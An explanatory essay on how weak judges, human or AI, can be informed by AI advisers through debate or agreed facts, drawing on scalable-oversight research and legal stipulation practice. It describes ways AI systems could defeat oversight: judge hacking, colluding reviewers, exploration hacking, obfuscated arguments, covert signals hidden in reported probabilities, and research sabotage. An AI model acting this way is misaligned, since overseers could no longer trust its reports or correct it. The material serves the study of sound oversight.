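# Agreed Facts or Opposing Arguments: Two Ways to Inform a Weak Judge of AI

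## The weak judge and the two ways of informing it

A weak judge is a person or an AI model that must decide a question its advisers understand better than it does. Jurors are in this position when engineers testify about a collapsed bridge, and people who supervise AI systems are increasingly in it too. Because such a judge cannot work out the answer alone, its decision depends heavily on how the advisers present the case. They can each argue a side and attack the other's, or they can agree on a statement of facts and give the judge that.

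Suppose a company takes payments online, and an AI coding agent has rewritten the code that sends payment requests to the bank. Two AI reviewers, A and B, have read the change and report to a manager who cannot read code but must decide whether the change is safe to release. If the bank does not answer a request, the new software sends it again, whereas the old software let the payment fail. All 412 automated tests pass, but none simulates a bank that takes the money and then fails to answer, in which case a customer might pay twice. A recommends release because it expects the bank to recognise the repeated request and ignore it. B recommends holding the change back because it expects the bank to take the money again.

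The manager knows none of this until somebody tells her. She also doesn't know whether either reviewer is competent, or whether its training has biased it towards approval.

### Why oversight takes this form

A manager who cannot read code is an extreme case, but people who can read it are moving towards her position. *When AI builds itself*, from the AI company Anthropic, reports that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the company's newly merged code by May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and the tool's team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). *How the Claude Code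 team does code review*, by Wang and two co-authors (2026), describes the team's aim as using as little human review time as it can without causing more incidents or more withdrawn changes.

Other companies are in a similar position. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Some 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code the agents wrote, and 58% said that when they review AI-written code themselves, they understand its intent but not every detail. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review and benefits from any finding that human reviewers are struggling, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

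Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, and in most recent experiments the judge is a smaller model standing in for a person. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's review system, Trębacz said the aim for code is that people's ability to verify it should grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

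The manager's verdict settles whether one change goes out. Developers can also use such verdicts to train a model, rewarding it whenever the judge approves, and then the judge's mistakes shape how the model behaves afterwards. The model may learn judge hacking, which means winning approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that approving flawed work does more harm in training than rejecting good work, because it teaches the model that flawed work is acceptable, while a wrong rejection only withholds a reward.

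### What the manager would read

In party argument, each side presents its own case and attacks the other's. The manager would get two short briefs and two replies. A's brief would probably open with the 412 passing tests, and B's with the customer who pays twice. In its reply, B would point out that no test simulates a bank that doesn't respond, and A would answer that this doesn't matter because the bank ignores repeats. The manager would then understand what the dispute is about, but she would have two confident, incompatible statements about how banks behave.

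An agreed account is a statement of facts that both sides have accepted before the judge sees it. (Its legal form is the stipulation, by which the parties to a lawsuit bind themselves to treat stated facts as established.) Here it might run as follows, with both reviewers' names at the bottom:

> 1. If the bank does not answer a payment request, the new software resends it after five seconds.
> 2. The change passes all 412 automated tests.
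> 3. No test simulates a bank that takes the money and then fails to answer.
> 4. The company can withdraw the change within ten minutes, but staff would have to refund any double payments by hand.

This is shorter and calmer than the briefs, and the manager does not have to wonder which reviewer to believe about any line. It contains no recommendation. It leaves out how the bank treats repeated requests, because the reviewers do not agree about that, and the manager has to work out for herself why line 3 matters. Advisers can agree on a conclusion as well as on facts. In the AI experiments they usually agree on an answer, so the judge has much less to work out but relies much more on the advisers' honesty.

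A neutral expert is an adviser chosen by or for the judge who belongs to neither side, such as an engineer from another department or a model from a different developer. The manager would read a single report. It might explain that the bank ignores a repeated request only if it carries the original reference number, and that the new software creates a new number each time, so double payments are likely. If the report is right, it is more useful than any of the other documents. But she has no rival account to compare it with, and she had to choose an expert in a subject she does not understand.

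These procedures can also be combined, with the sides agreeing on what they can and arguing about the rest. A and B would sign the four lines above, then each write a paragraph on how the bank handles repeats. That remaining dispute is the crux, the premise or step that causes the disagreement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI procedure built around the crux. Two models look for it in each other's arguments, and at every turn each model either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. If they still disagree after the last turn, the judge chooses.

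### The conditions that experiments compare

AI researchers have mostly studied party argument under the name "debate", which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Researchers have two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, to evaluate or train the models. They need a baseline to tell whether the arguing helps.

| Condition | What the manager would read |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | The change and its description, with nothing from either reviewer |
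| Consultancy | One reviewer's case, with no opponent, and often its answers to her questions |
| Double consultancy | A's case and B's case, neither reviewer having seen the other's |
| Debate | A's case and B's case, then each reviewer's reply to the other |

Having the judge decide alone shows whether advice helps. Consultancy is harder to interpret as a comparison because the results depend on who chooses the consultant's answer. In the usual version, the experimenters assign the answer, and half the time they assign the wrong one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe this as a simulated worst case of training on human feedback, in which the people giving the feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge who always agreed with such a consultant would be right exactly 50% of the time, however good the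 consultant was. In open consultancy, the model picks its own answer, so the same judge would be right as often as the consultant. Debate can therefore look more impressive against the assigned version than against the open one, and Kenton and colleagues concede that the assigned version is probably a weak baseline.

Judges tend to agree with the consultant. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that, before retraining, its judge model sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right in only half the cases. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often as the consultant grew stronger, and became less accurate as a result.

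Arnesen and colleagues introduced double consultancy to deal with part of this problem. The judge sees a case for each answer, so a bias towards agreeing doesn't obviously favour either one, but neither adviser can respond to the other. Any remaining advantage of debate must then come from the replies. In the manager's case, that advantage is whatever she gains from B pointing out the gap in A's tests, beyond what B would have written without reading A's brief.

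Experiments also differ in what makes the judge weak. In hidden-information experiments, the advisers can read material that the judge cannot, typically a long story or article from which they select quotations. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an artificial handicap, because future AI systems will probably exceed people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to documents. They therefore also tested judges that could see everything but were less able than the advisers. The manager faces both problems. She can open the code but will learn nothing from it, and the bank's technical rules may be in a document she has never heard of.

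### False statements and omissions

An adviser can mislead a judge by stating something false or by omission, which means leaving out a true fact that would have changed the judge's decision. If A writes that the tests cover a bank that fails to answer, A is stating something false. If A writes only that all 412 tests pass, the statement is true but omits that the tests don't cover this case, and the manager will very likely release the change.

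A checker can test a false statement, but to catch an omission the manager would have to know what to ask for. In Kenton and colleagues' hidden-information experiments, a tool confirmed that each quoted passage appeared in the article. This kept advisers from getting away with invented quotations, but it had no bearing on which passages they chose to leave out. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that in an earlier experiment with human consultants, by Michael and colleagues, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

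The procedures may well differ in which of these they prevent. An agreed account gives each side a veto over every line. B can refuse to sign a false claim about the tests, but A can also refuse to sign line 3, and the manager would then read a three-line account with no sign that a line was missing. Under party argument nobody has a veto, so B can tell her about the missing test whatever A prefers, but A can also tell her something untrue, which she must then weigh against B's denial. Neither procedure will reveal the gap in the tests if neither reviewer knows about it, or if both would rather she did not hear of it.

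### Where the positions part

Those who favour party argument and those who favour an agreed account therefore disagree first about which facts reach the judge. The answer depends on what each adviser knows and stands to gain, and on whether anyone can force the disclosure of a fact that hurts one side.

They also disagree about whether a weak judge can weigh arguments. In Jiang and colleagues' mathematical model, a judge with no ability of its own picks between two opposing answers at random, so it is right half the time. On that view, debate helps only as much as the judge can learn from it. Actual judges can do worse than chance, because the wrong side may argue better. On one set of very hard questions in the same paper, a judge that had read a debate chose correctly only 32.6% of the time, although one of the two debaters always held the right answer.

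An agreed account spares the judge that task, but only by treating the advisers' agreement as evidence of truth. If A and B are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, then when they agree they are right about 99% of the time. If they have the same blind spots, their agreement is no better evidence than one opinion, and the figure stays at 90%. Two copies of one model are probably closer to the second case. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, reports 51 occasions on which a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. On 29 of them, the second model found a serious bug. These are one person's logs, and a developer may well seek a second opinion on riskier changes, so the proportion means little for code in general, but it does suggest that reviewers of the same make can miss the same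 things. Jiang and colleagues call it the agreement trap when both advisers settle on the same wrong answer. Their experiments assume broadly honest advisers, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might collaborate to deceive the judge.

Noticing an error depends on the judge continuing to check. Jiang and colleagues' judge adopted the advisers' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. This was sensible for a judge much weaker than its advisers, but it would almost always have missed an agreement trap. Debate does not guarantee that a judge will keep checking either. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the judges verified far less once a critic joined, summarising the critic's objection as testimony instead of testing it. People can also be tempted to stop checking. OpenAI has an AI reviewer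 read every change its engineers propose, and in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn of a serious risk that teams will mistake a clean review for a guarantee of safety.

Zhang and colleagues count a question to the adviser as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the adviser answers. The manager could meet that standard without reading any code. She could take a list of forty situations that the payment software must handle, pick ten at random, and have an engineer test them. If the software fails in one of the forty, she has a one in four chance of finding out. This works only if the list includes the silent bank, and she may have to rely on the reviewers to write the list.

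## The case for letting each side argue

If the manager picks situations to test at random, she makes no use of what the reviewers know. B already suspects that the trouble lies with a silent bank, and would point her straight to it if the procedure rewarded B for exposing the weakness. The main attraction of party argument is that the adviser who gains most from a flaw searches for it, and the judge examines only what that adviser finds. Adversarial trials and economic models of rival advocates rely on the same incentive.

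*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a way of training AI systems. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a person decides which model gave the most true and useful information. One model's gain is the other's loss. Unlike opposing lawyers, the models may take the same position, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, developers could skip the debate and ask for the answer directly, hoping the model has learned to give answers that withstand an opponent's criticism.

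### The premises

The argument starts from a conflict of interest between the debaters. Only one can win, so B gains nothing by leaving a false statement unchallenged, and A has to allow for this when choosing what to say. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both models whenever both are honest. They noted that nobody can define honesty in advance for questions the judge cannot answer, so the pair could collect the reward by telling the same consistent lie.

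B must also be able to find what is wrong with A's answer. If A is much stronger than B, it may be able to lie in ways that B cannot refute. Developers can keep the debaters evenly matched by having one model play both parts. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal computations, which should make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

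The judge then has to recognise the flaw when B points it out. This step depends on the proposal's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar must keep a false story consistent with everything the other side might raise, while the honest debater needs only one contradiction. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters describing a photograph that the judge cannot see. The honest one says it shows a cat and marks the cat's green eye with a small rectangle. The liar says it shows a dog on a lawn, and that the green is a blade of grass. But a blade of grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so the liar needs another story. When the researchers played this game informally, they found it extremely difficult to lie. They still think the claim should be tested separately in each setting.

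Finally, the judge need only check the end of one line of argument. A's case for releasing the payment software might look like this:

- The change is safe to release.
  - **1.** It passes all 412 tests.
  - **2.** No customer will pay twice.
    - **2a.** The bank ignores a repeated request if it carries the original reference number.
    - **2b.** The software puts the original reference number on every repeat.
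  - **3.** The company can withdraw the change within ten minutes.

Suppose 2b is false because the software creates a new number each time. B attacks claim 2, A defends it with 2a and 2b, and B attacks 2b. A log from a trial run contains both requests, and the manager can see that the two numbers differ, even though she cannot read the code. Debate fails if the evidence can be faked, so the log must be one that neither reviewer can forge. She reaches a verdict without examining 1, 2a or 3. If each claim rested on three others, for ten levels, there would be 59,049 claims at the bottom of the tree, and she would examine only one of them.

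One path can stand in for the whole tree because the debaters choose it. If B had a better argument, B would have made it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot judge an expert's moves but can count the score at the end. The comparison depends on both sides playing well, since a win over a careless opponent is poor evidence about the moves nobody tried.

### What a limited judge could settle in theory

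Complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues use it to estimate how much debate could widen the range of questions a judge can answer. They replace the human judge with a reliable program that can do only quick calculations, and assume the debaters play perfectly. Alone, this judge can answer questions it can work out quickly, a class known as P. With one adviser, it can also answer questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check, such as a sudoku (NP). With two opposed debaters and enough turns, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

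Counting prime numbers illustrates the method. Suppose A says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. The judge asks A to split the count, and A says there are four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. These add up to seven, so at least one of these counts must be too high. B knows that the only primes in the second half are 11 and 13, so B picks that half. A now says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. B picks the second group, and A splits it into one prime from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. B picks the last pair, and A has to name a prime in it. If A says 15, the judge divides it by three and sees that A is wrong. The judge only has to add a few small numbers and test one. For primes up to a trillion, the debate would take about forty splits.

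Irving and colleagues call all this an analogy. A person is not a reliable program, and they worry that people may believe what they want to hear or lose track of a debate a hundred statements long. Their one formal experiment used images of handwritten digits and no language. A judge program that saw six random pixels identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it didn't have to. The judge only had to recognise a digit, so this is weak evidence about arguments, but it suggests that making a liar commit to one story helps.

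### Silence as agreement

B never mentioned the withdrawal time, and the manager assumed claim 3 was true. Every debate of this kind relies on treating silence as agreement. In the 2018 proposal, a debater resigns when it no longer expects to change the judge's mind. In the photograph game, each debater may reveal one pixel. If A says that a pixel is green and B doesn't reveal its own pixel, Irving and colleagues treat B's choice as an admission that A is right.

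Later designs have formal rules for what happens when a debater stays silent. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a system in which a debater gives up part of its score to take a dispute further, and the debate ends if neither debater will do so. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a protocol in which A reports a long calculation step by step. B may stop it at any point by objecting to a step, which the verifier then checks. If B never objects, the verifier accepts the last line of A's calculation without checking any of it.

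A debate therefore produces something close to an agreed account, but it is harder to interpret because neither side has explicitly endorsed it. B needs only one flaw to win, so its silence about claim 3 may mean that it accepts the claim, or only that claim 2 was a better target. The verdict on the release is the same either way, but the manager should not tell her own boss that both reviewers confirmed the ten minutes.

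How much the manager can learn from B's silence depends on how likely B is to find and report a fault. Suppose that one change in five is faulty and that B never raises a false alarm. If B would find and report nine faults in ten, its silence lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to about 2%. If B would report only half of them, the chance is still 11%. The manager can't distinguish these cases from silence alone, so she needs independent evidence about B, perhaps from planting known faults and counting how many B reports.

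B may fail to report a fault because it cannot see it. This is more likely when one model plays both parts, since the two sides share blind spots. B may also see the fault but have no reason to mention it. Irving and colleagues describe a training cycle in which both models become honest, forget how to point out lies because there are none to practise on, and then lose for a while to a model that starts lying again. They also consider a model that hacks the debate software so that both sides win for ever. In each case, the judge would see two advisers and no objection.

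Even a capable and willing opponent has little to challenge when every statement is accurate. In Holland and colleagues' mathematical model, A can shift each probability it reports slightly, within the margin the protocol allows, to convey information about an unrelated matter. Each step may convey very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps, while A keeps winning and the verdict stays correct. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose that the cross-examiner look for discrepancies that persist from step to step.

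### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, B always knew which half was wrong. But when Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics problems, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

RSA-2048 illustrates the difficulty. It is an enormous number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. Debater A argues that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and therefore has none at all. Debater B can run a standard test which shows that factors exist, so B knows that one of the two claims is false. But B can't tell which one without finding a factor, which neither debater can do. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because almost every small range contains no factor, and A's claim will nearly always be true when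 the judge finally checks one.

This is an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would fool anyone in practice, because B could explain that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. They were more worried by the physics debates, where a general method seemed to work. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would support its answer and has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. It assumes the subclaim and repeats the process. After enough rounds, it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything, and it doesn't need to know which assumptions are false.

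The judge has no good rule for these cases. If B loses whenever it cannot name the flaw, a debater can win by obfuscating. If B can win by saying there must be a mistake somewhere, B can defeat any long honest argument the same way. Checking a sample of steps doesn't help much either. In an argument with a thousand necessary steps and one mistake, fifty random checks will miss the mistake 95% of the time.

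The honest side also can't always write out its full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may reach its answer by a short calculation when the version a person could check is too long to produce. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would probably expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believe that many important decisions lack such an argument. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of something from long experience, yet unable to give a case that a layperson could verify.

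### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by giving B an easier job. B only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, instead of finding the flaw, and A has to show that the estimates are wrong.

1. A, the prover, answers the question. B, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes, and A earns a small starting reward if its answer fits B's estimate.
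2. A breaks the answer down into a few subclaims.
3. B gives probabilities for the subclaims, including the chance that they are all true together.
4. A picks one subclaim and says whether B's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They break that subclaim down in the same way, and continue until they reach something that a person can judge directly.
6. In each round, A gains points if B's estimate was wrong in the direction A named, and loses points if it was wrong in the other. B's next set of estimates serves as the check until the last round, when the person's judgment does. Later rounds carry more points.

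Suppose A has split a false answer into ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. B rates each one 90% likely to be true, and adds that they cannot all be true. If A takes one of them to the final check and says that B's figure is too low, it gains 0.1 points in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so its average gain is zero. A's ignorance of the flaw now works against A, because A cannot show that any particular estimate is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that B, using not much more computation than A, can always find estimates that A cannot, on average, tell from the truth.

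If B rates a true answer too low, an honest A can do better by picking, in every round, the subclaim where B's estimate is furthest off. Eventually B's estimates contradict one another or the person rules against B. Later rounds carry more points, so B loses more by being caught once than it gained by lying until then.

But B has a loophole. It could rate each of ten true subclaims at 90% instead of 100%, and if A's argument needs all ten, B could reject the whole answer while being only slightly wrong about each part. To close the loophole, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require an honest A to use a stable argument, which small errors cannot overturn. An argument is ρ-stable (rho-stable) if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. Their example is the claim that most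 studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. For an argument that needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10.

If A is right but has only a fragile argument, A will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the error is on the safe side. They also assume that A can correctly answer every subclaim it raises, and that training lets B keep adapting to A's current strategy. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. In their proof, the computation B needs grows at least eightfold with every extra subclaim, which limits A to a handful at a time. In an earlier version of the paper, the main theorem had an error in the definition of stability, which three of the six authors found and corrected.

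*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same class of problems more simply, and its guarantee holds for each individual question. B first calculates how fragile A's argument is, and A loses if it is too fragile. Otherwise B picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities set by a formula, and the debate continues from that subclaim. If A says that two thirds of the papers support a claim when no more than half do, at least a quarter of the papers A lists as supporting it must be wrong, so one random pick has at least a one in four chance of finding an error. If A says that 50 out of 99 papers support it, one bad paper would be enough to change the answer, and B would have to check all fifty to be sure of finding it. With ρ at 4 and three levels of subclaims, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, and about 190 debates would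 catch it 95% of the time. With 99 subclaims at each step, checking the whole tree would mean judging 970,299 claims.

B's part here is mechanical, so in principle ordinary software could play it, and nobody would have to rely on B's willingness to object. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) goes further by removing the opponent, so that a single model proves its answer to the judge. But one of its two methods works only if the calculation still gives the right result when a small share of the human answers are wrong. Li and colleagues identify this condition as a special case of their own.

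Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. Suppose the payment software is safe only if it handles all forty situations correctly. One failure overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 40, and a random pick has a one in forty chance of finding the failure, which is no better than the manager could do without a debate. For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise that A supply enough tests that the case does not depend on any single one. That helps when several tests would reveal the same fault, but here only a test with a silent bank would reveal it. If B knows about the silent bank, ordinary debate will lead the manager to it. If nobody knows, a fragile honest argument and an obfuscated one still look the same, and both protocols reject both arguments.

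### What a safety case would need

A developer would still have to connect theorems like these to a particular AI system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what that would take. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one is about an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

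The developer must first show that training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can. The main obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. If the model withheld good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them, B's silence would be only weak evidence that no good counterargument exists. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for detecting exploration hacking, but know of no robust method.

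The second claim is that an agent that debates well will mostly give correct answers. This requires a protocol that can handle obfuscated arguments, and human judges whose mistakes are not systematic. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones would lead to judge hacking. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgment to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

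The developer must also show that the agent will not become much less accurate once it is in use. Buhl and colleagues propose continuing to debate its answers and actions and to retrain it on the results. Finally, the remaining errors must be tolerable where the agent is used. If 1% of approvals are wrong and a company releases 500 approved changes a week, about five of them will be faulty. The payment company could probably accept that, since it can withdraw a change in ten minutes and refund its customers. The same error rate would be unacceptable if a single mistake could cause a disaster, and Buhl and colleagues say that their argument does not extend to such cases.

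They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment safety cases take their name and rationale from safety-critical industries but differ considerably from practice in those industries. In particular, they put too little emphasis on reducing hazards over a system's whole life. Buhl and colleagues' last claim partly answers this, because it addresses how much damage the errors that get through could do.

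## The case for agreeing the facts first, as courts do

In a debate, the judge treats a claim as settled if nobody attacks it, and has to guess why nobody did. Courts often avoid this guesswork by asking the two sides to write down, before the hearing, what they both accept and what they still dispute. The sides then argue only about the disputed points. They usually have a duty to agree wherever they fairly can, so neither side can make the other prove the obvious.

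A weak judge may go wrong on any point she has to decide, so it helps to give her fewer of them. Supporters also say that opponents who compare their positions line by line often find they disagree about less than they thought. Most of the evidence for this comes from people who designed or ran the procedures.

### The duty to stipulate

The US Tax Court hears disputes between taxpayers and the Internal Revenue Service. Its *Rule 91. Stipulations for Trial* requires the two sides to stipulate every relevant matter on which they can agree or fairly should, apart from privileged material. This includes facts, documents, evidence, opinions and how the law applies to the facts. A party cannot refuse because the other side has the burden of proof or because it thinks an undisputed fact is irrelevant, although it may note an objection to the fact's relevance in the stipulation.

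A rule like this would weaken each reviewer's veto over the manager's agreed account. A could no longer keep out line 3, about the missing test, because the line is true. A would have to sign it and could add only that it considers the line irrelevant. But B would still have to propose the line.

The parties put each item in its own numbered paragraph, attach the documents, sign the stipulation and file it by the start of the trial. It then counts as evidence without anyone having to present it. In its manual *Stipulating Facts and Documents* (2012), the IRS tells its lawyers to include only facts they know to be true and to leave out conclusions and arguments. They can accept that a document is genuine without accepting that its contents are true. One model opening paragraph states that the words "partnership" and "lease" are used for convenience, and that the IRS still denies that the deals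 were partnerships or leases. Otherwise the taxpayer might argue that the IRS had conceded the case through its choice of words.

If one side will not cooperate, the other can ask the court to step in:

1. At least 45 days before the court calls the cases listed for trial, the willing side files a motion. It gives the exact wording of each proposed paragraph, with its sources and reasons, and shows that the other side has had access to those sources.
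2. The court orders the reluctant side to explain why it should not treat the paragraphs as admitted.
3. The reluctant side has 20 days to respond. It must identify what it accepts, and may offer different wording. If it disputes all or part of a paragraph, it must give its own sources and reasons.
4. If it does not respond to a paragraph, or responds evasively, the court treats that paragraph as stipulated.

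In this procedure, the court leaves genuine disputes for the trial and does not weigh one side's evidence against the other's unless some of it is obviously not credible. A party with some credible evidence against a fact, even weak evidence, can therefore keep that fact out of the stipulation.

Step 4 treats silence as agreement, as debate does, but here the silence is easier to interpret because the reluctant side has seen the exact wording and knows what happens if it does not reply. B could no longer skip a doubtful claim to focus on a better target, because it would lose the right to contest the claim it skipped.

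Once signed, the stipulation binds the parties as a conclusive admission. It has no effect in any other case, so conceding a point is less risky. The court will consider an objection at the start of the trial, or later for good cause. After that, it lets a party qualify or contradict the stipulation only "if justice requires". The rule contains no further test, and the IRS tells its lawyers to expect the court to refuse such requests.

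### What the judge gains and gives up

According to the IRS manual, the purpose of stipulating is to limit the trial to the facts in dispute, and the court takes a "dim view" of lawyers who use trial time to prove something they could have stipulated. In some cases the judge decides from the agreed facts alone, without a trial.

The judge, however, has to accept what the parties have agreed. In *Verkouteren v. District of Columbia*, Judge McGowan (1965) overturned a decision of the District's tax court for this reason. A company had dissolved and given its owners shares in a hotel that it had bought for $20,480. The owners sold the shares three days later for $390,000. Both sides stipulated that the owners had made the sale, and argued only about how to tax their gain. Because only three days had passed, the tax court decided that the company must really have arranged the sale before it dissolved.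 On that theory the money counted as a dividend.

The appeal court held that the tax court could not make a finding that contradicted the stipulation, on an issue that neither side had raised or had a chance to answer. It did not say that the theory was wrong. This rule protects the parties from surprise, but it also means that a judge who suspects that both sides have described a transaction wrongly cannot substitute her own account. Most weak judges would never notice such an error, so they lose less by the rule than an expert judge would.

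The wording also depends on who writes the first draft. The IRS encourages its lawyers to write it because this gives them more influence over the language and substance. The IRS also requires its lawyers to help taxpayers without a lawyer include the facts that support the taxpayer's side, so that the court can reach the correct result. These taxpayers rely on their opponent to act in good faith, and the stipulation may be unfair if the opponent does not.

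### When the experts have to meet

Lawyers can usually agree on what a tax return contains, but they may not know enough to agree on why a bridge collapsed. In England and Wales, Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules allows a judge to order the two sides' experts to discuss the issues and write a joint statement that lists what they agree on and what they dispute, and summarises why they disagree. Their agreement binds the parties only if the parties accept it, so it has less legal force than a stipulation in the US Tax Court.

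The reasons are especially useful to a weak judge. If A and B write only that they disagree about whether a customer could pay twice, the manager is no better off. If they also had to give their reasons, A would add that the bank ignores repeats that carry the original reference number, and B would add that the software creates a new number each time. They would then see that they do not disagree about the bank, and they could check the log together and settle the matter before it reached her.

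This works only if the experts talk to each other. Rix (2024), in *When the joint statement is no more than really two statements*, recalls drafting several joint statements before meetings and being told by the other side's experts that they would send him text to insert. The judge then receives two separate opinions in one document. Rix also criticises experts who wait until they are in the witness box to make a concession they could have made at the meeting. His experience shows that experts can comply with the duty in form but not in substance, though it doesn't show how often they do.

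Australian courts go further by having the experts testify together after they have met, a practice formally called concurrent evidence but known to lawyers as hot-tubbing. *'Hot-Tubbing'* (Pepper, 2015) describes the usual procedure in the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, which decides planning and environmental disputes. After the parties identify the issues and each expert writes a report, the experts confer without lawyers and write a joint report on what they agree on, what they dispute and why. At the hearing they take the oath together and sit side by side. Each explains the remaining dispute in their own words, and questions the other experts or comments on their evidence. The lawyers then cross-examine.

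Several rules are meant to make experts less partial to the side that pays them. Their main duty is to the court, and they must not follow an instruction to avoid agreement. Their discussions at the conference are generally confidential, because an expert can concede a point more easily in private than in front of a client. Pepper also expects experts to moderate extreme views when they have to justify them to colleagues. But some experts have agreed at the conference and then changed their position after talking to the lawyers. Others have refused to agree until the first day of the hearing, after the parties had paid to prepare for a dispute that did not exist.

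The timing of the experts' discussions may matter. In Queensland's Planning and Environment Court, experts confer before they write individual reports, so they have not yet committed to an answer on paper. Judge Rackemann of that court considers this more useful than waiting for a joint session at trial.

### What judges report

Judges have mostly praised concurrent evidence. Peter McClellan, who did more than anyone to spread it in New South Wales, said that evidence that might once have taken days could be heard in half the time, or as little as a fifth. A tribunal in Western Australia heard a dispute about traffic engineering in less than a day and estimated that the usual method would have taken a week or more. In another case there about farmland, the experts conferred during the hearing, resolved every issue about what the land could support, and together mapped the productive areas.

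Judges also say that they understand the evidence better. Peter Heerey of the Federal Court pointed out that a judge who hears the experts together does not have to compare one expert's evidence with a half-remembered impression of another's from weeks before. Steven Rares, of the same court, thought experts were less likely to dodge a question when a colleague beside them could expose a bad answer immediately. Debate relies on the same check, but here the judge needs it only for the points that the joint report leaves open.

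*Merton and the Hot Tub* (Edmond, 2009) collects several cases that went badly. In one, the judge watched the session turn into an "interdisciplinary brawl". In another, two sets of planning experts each considered the other's data and methods useless. In a third, the experts could not even agree on an accurate record of their own meetings. In a dispute over a medical diagnosis, the session was orderly and clarified some points, but neither expert changed their mind and the tribunal still had to choose between them.

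A weak judge may choose badly between experts who disagree. Justice Davies, an Australian critic of the practice, warned that a judge might unwittingly side with the more articulate and authoritative expert, and that the risk grows as the question gets harder. In a negligence case he decided, McClellan was impressed by a doctor who made reasonable concessions and less impressed by two who did not always do so. Edmond objects that a judge can learn little from such impressions about whether an opinion is reliable or how many other doctors share it. An expert who knew that judges reward concessions could concede minor points and hold firm on the one that mattered.

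### Edmond's objections

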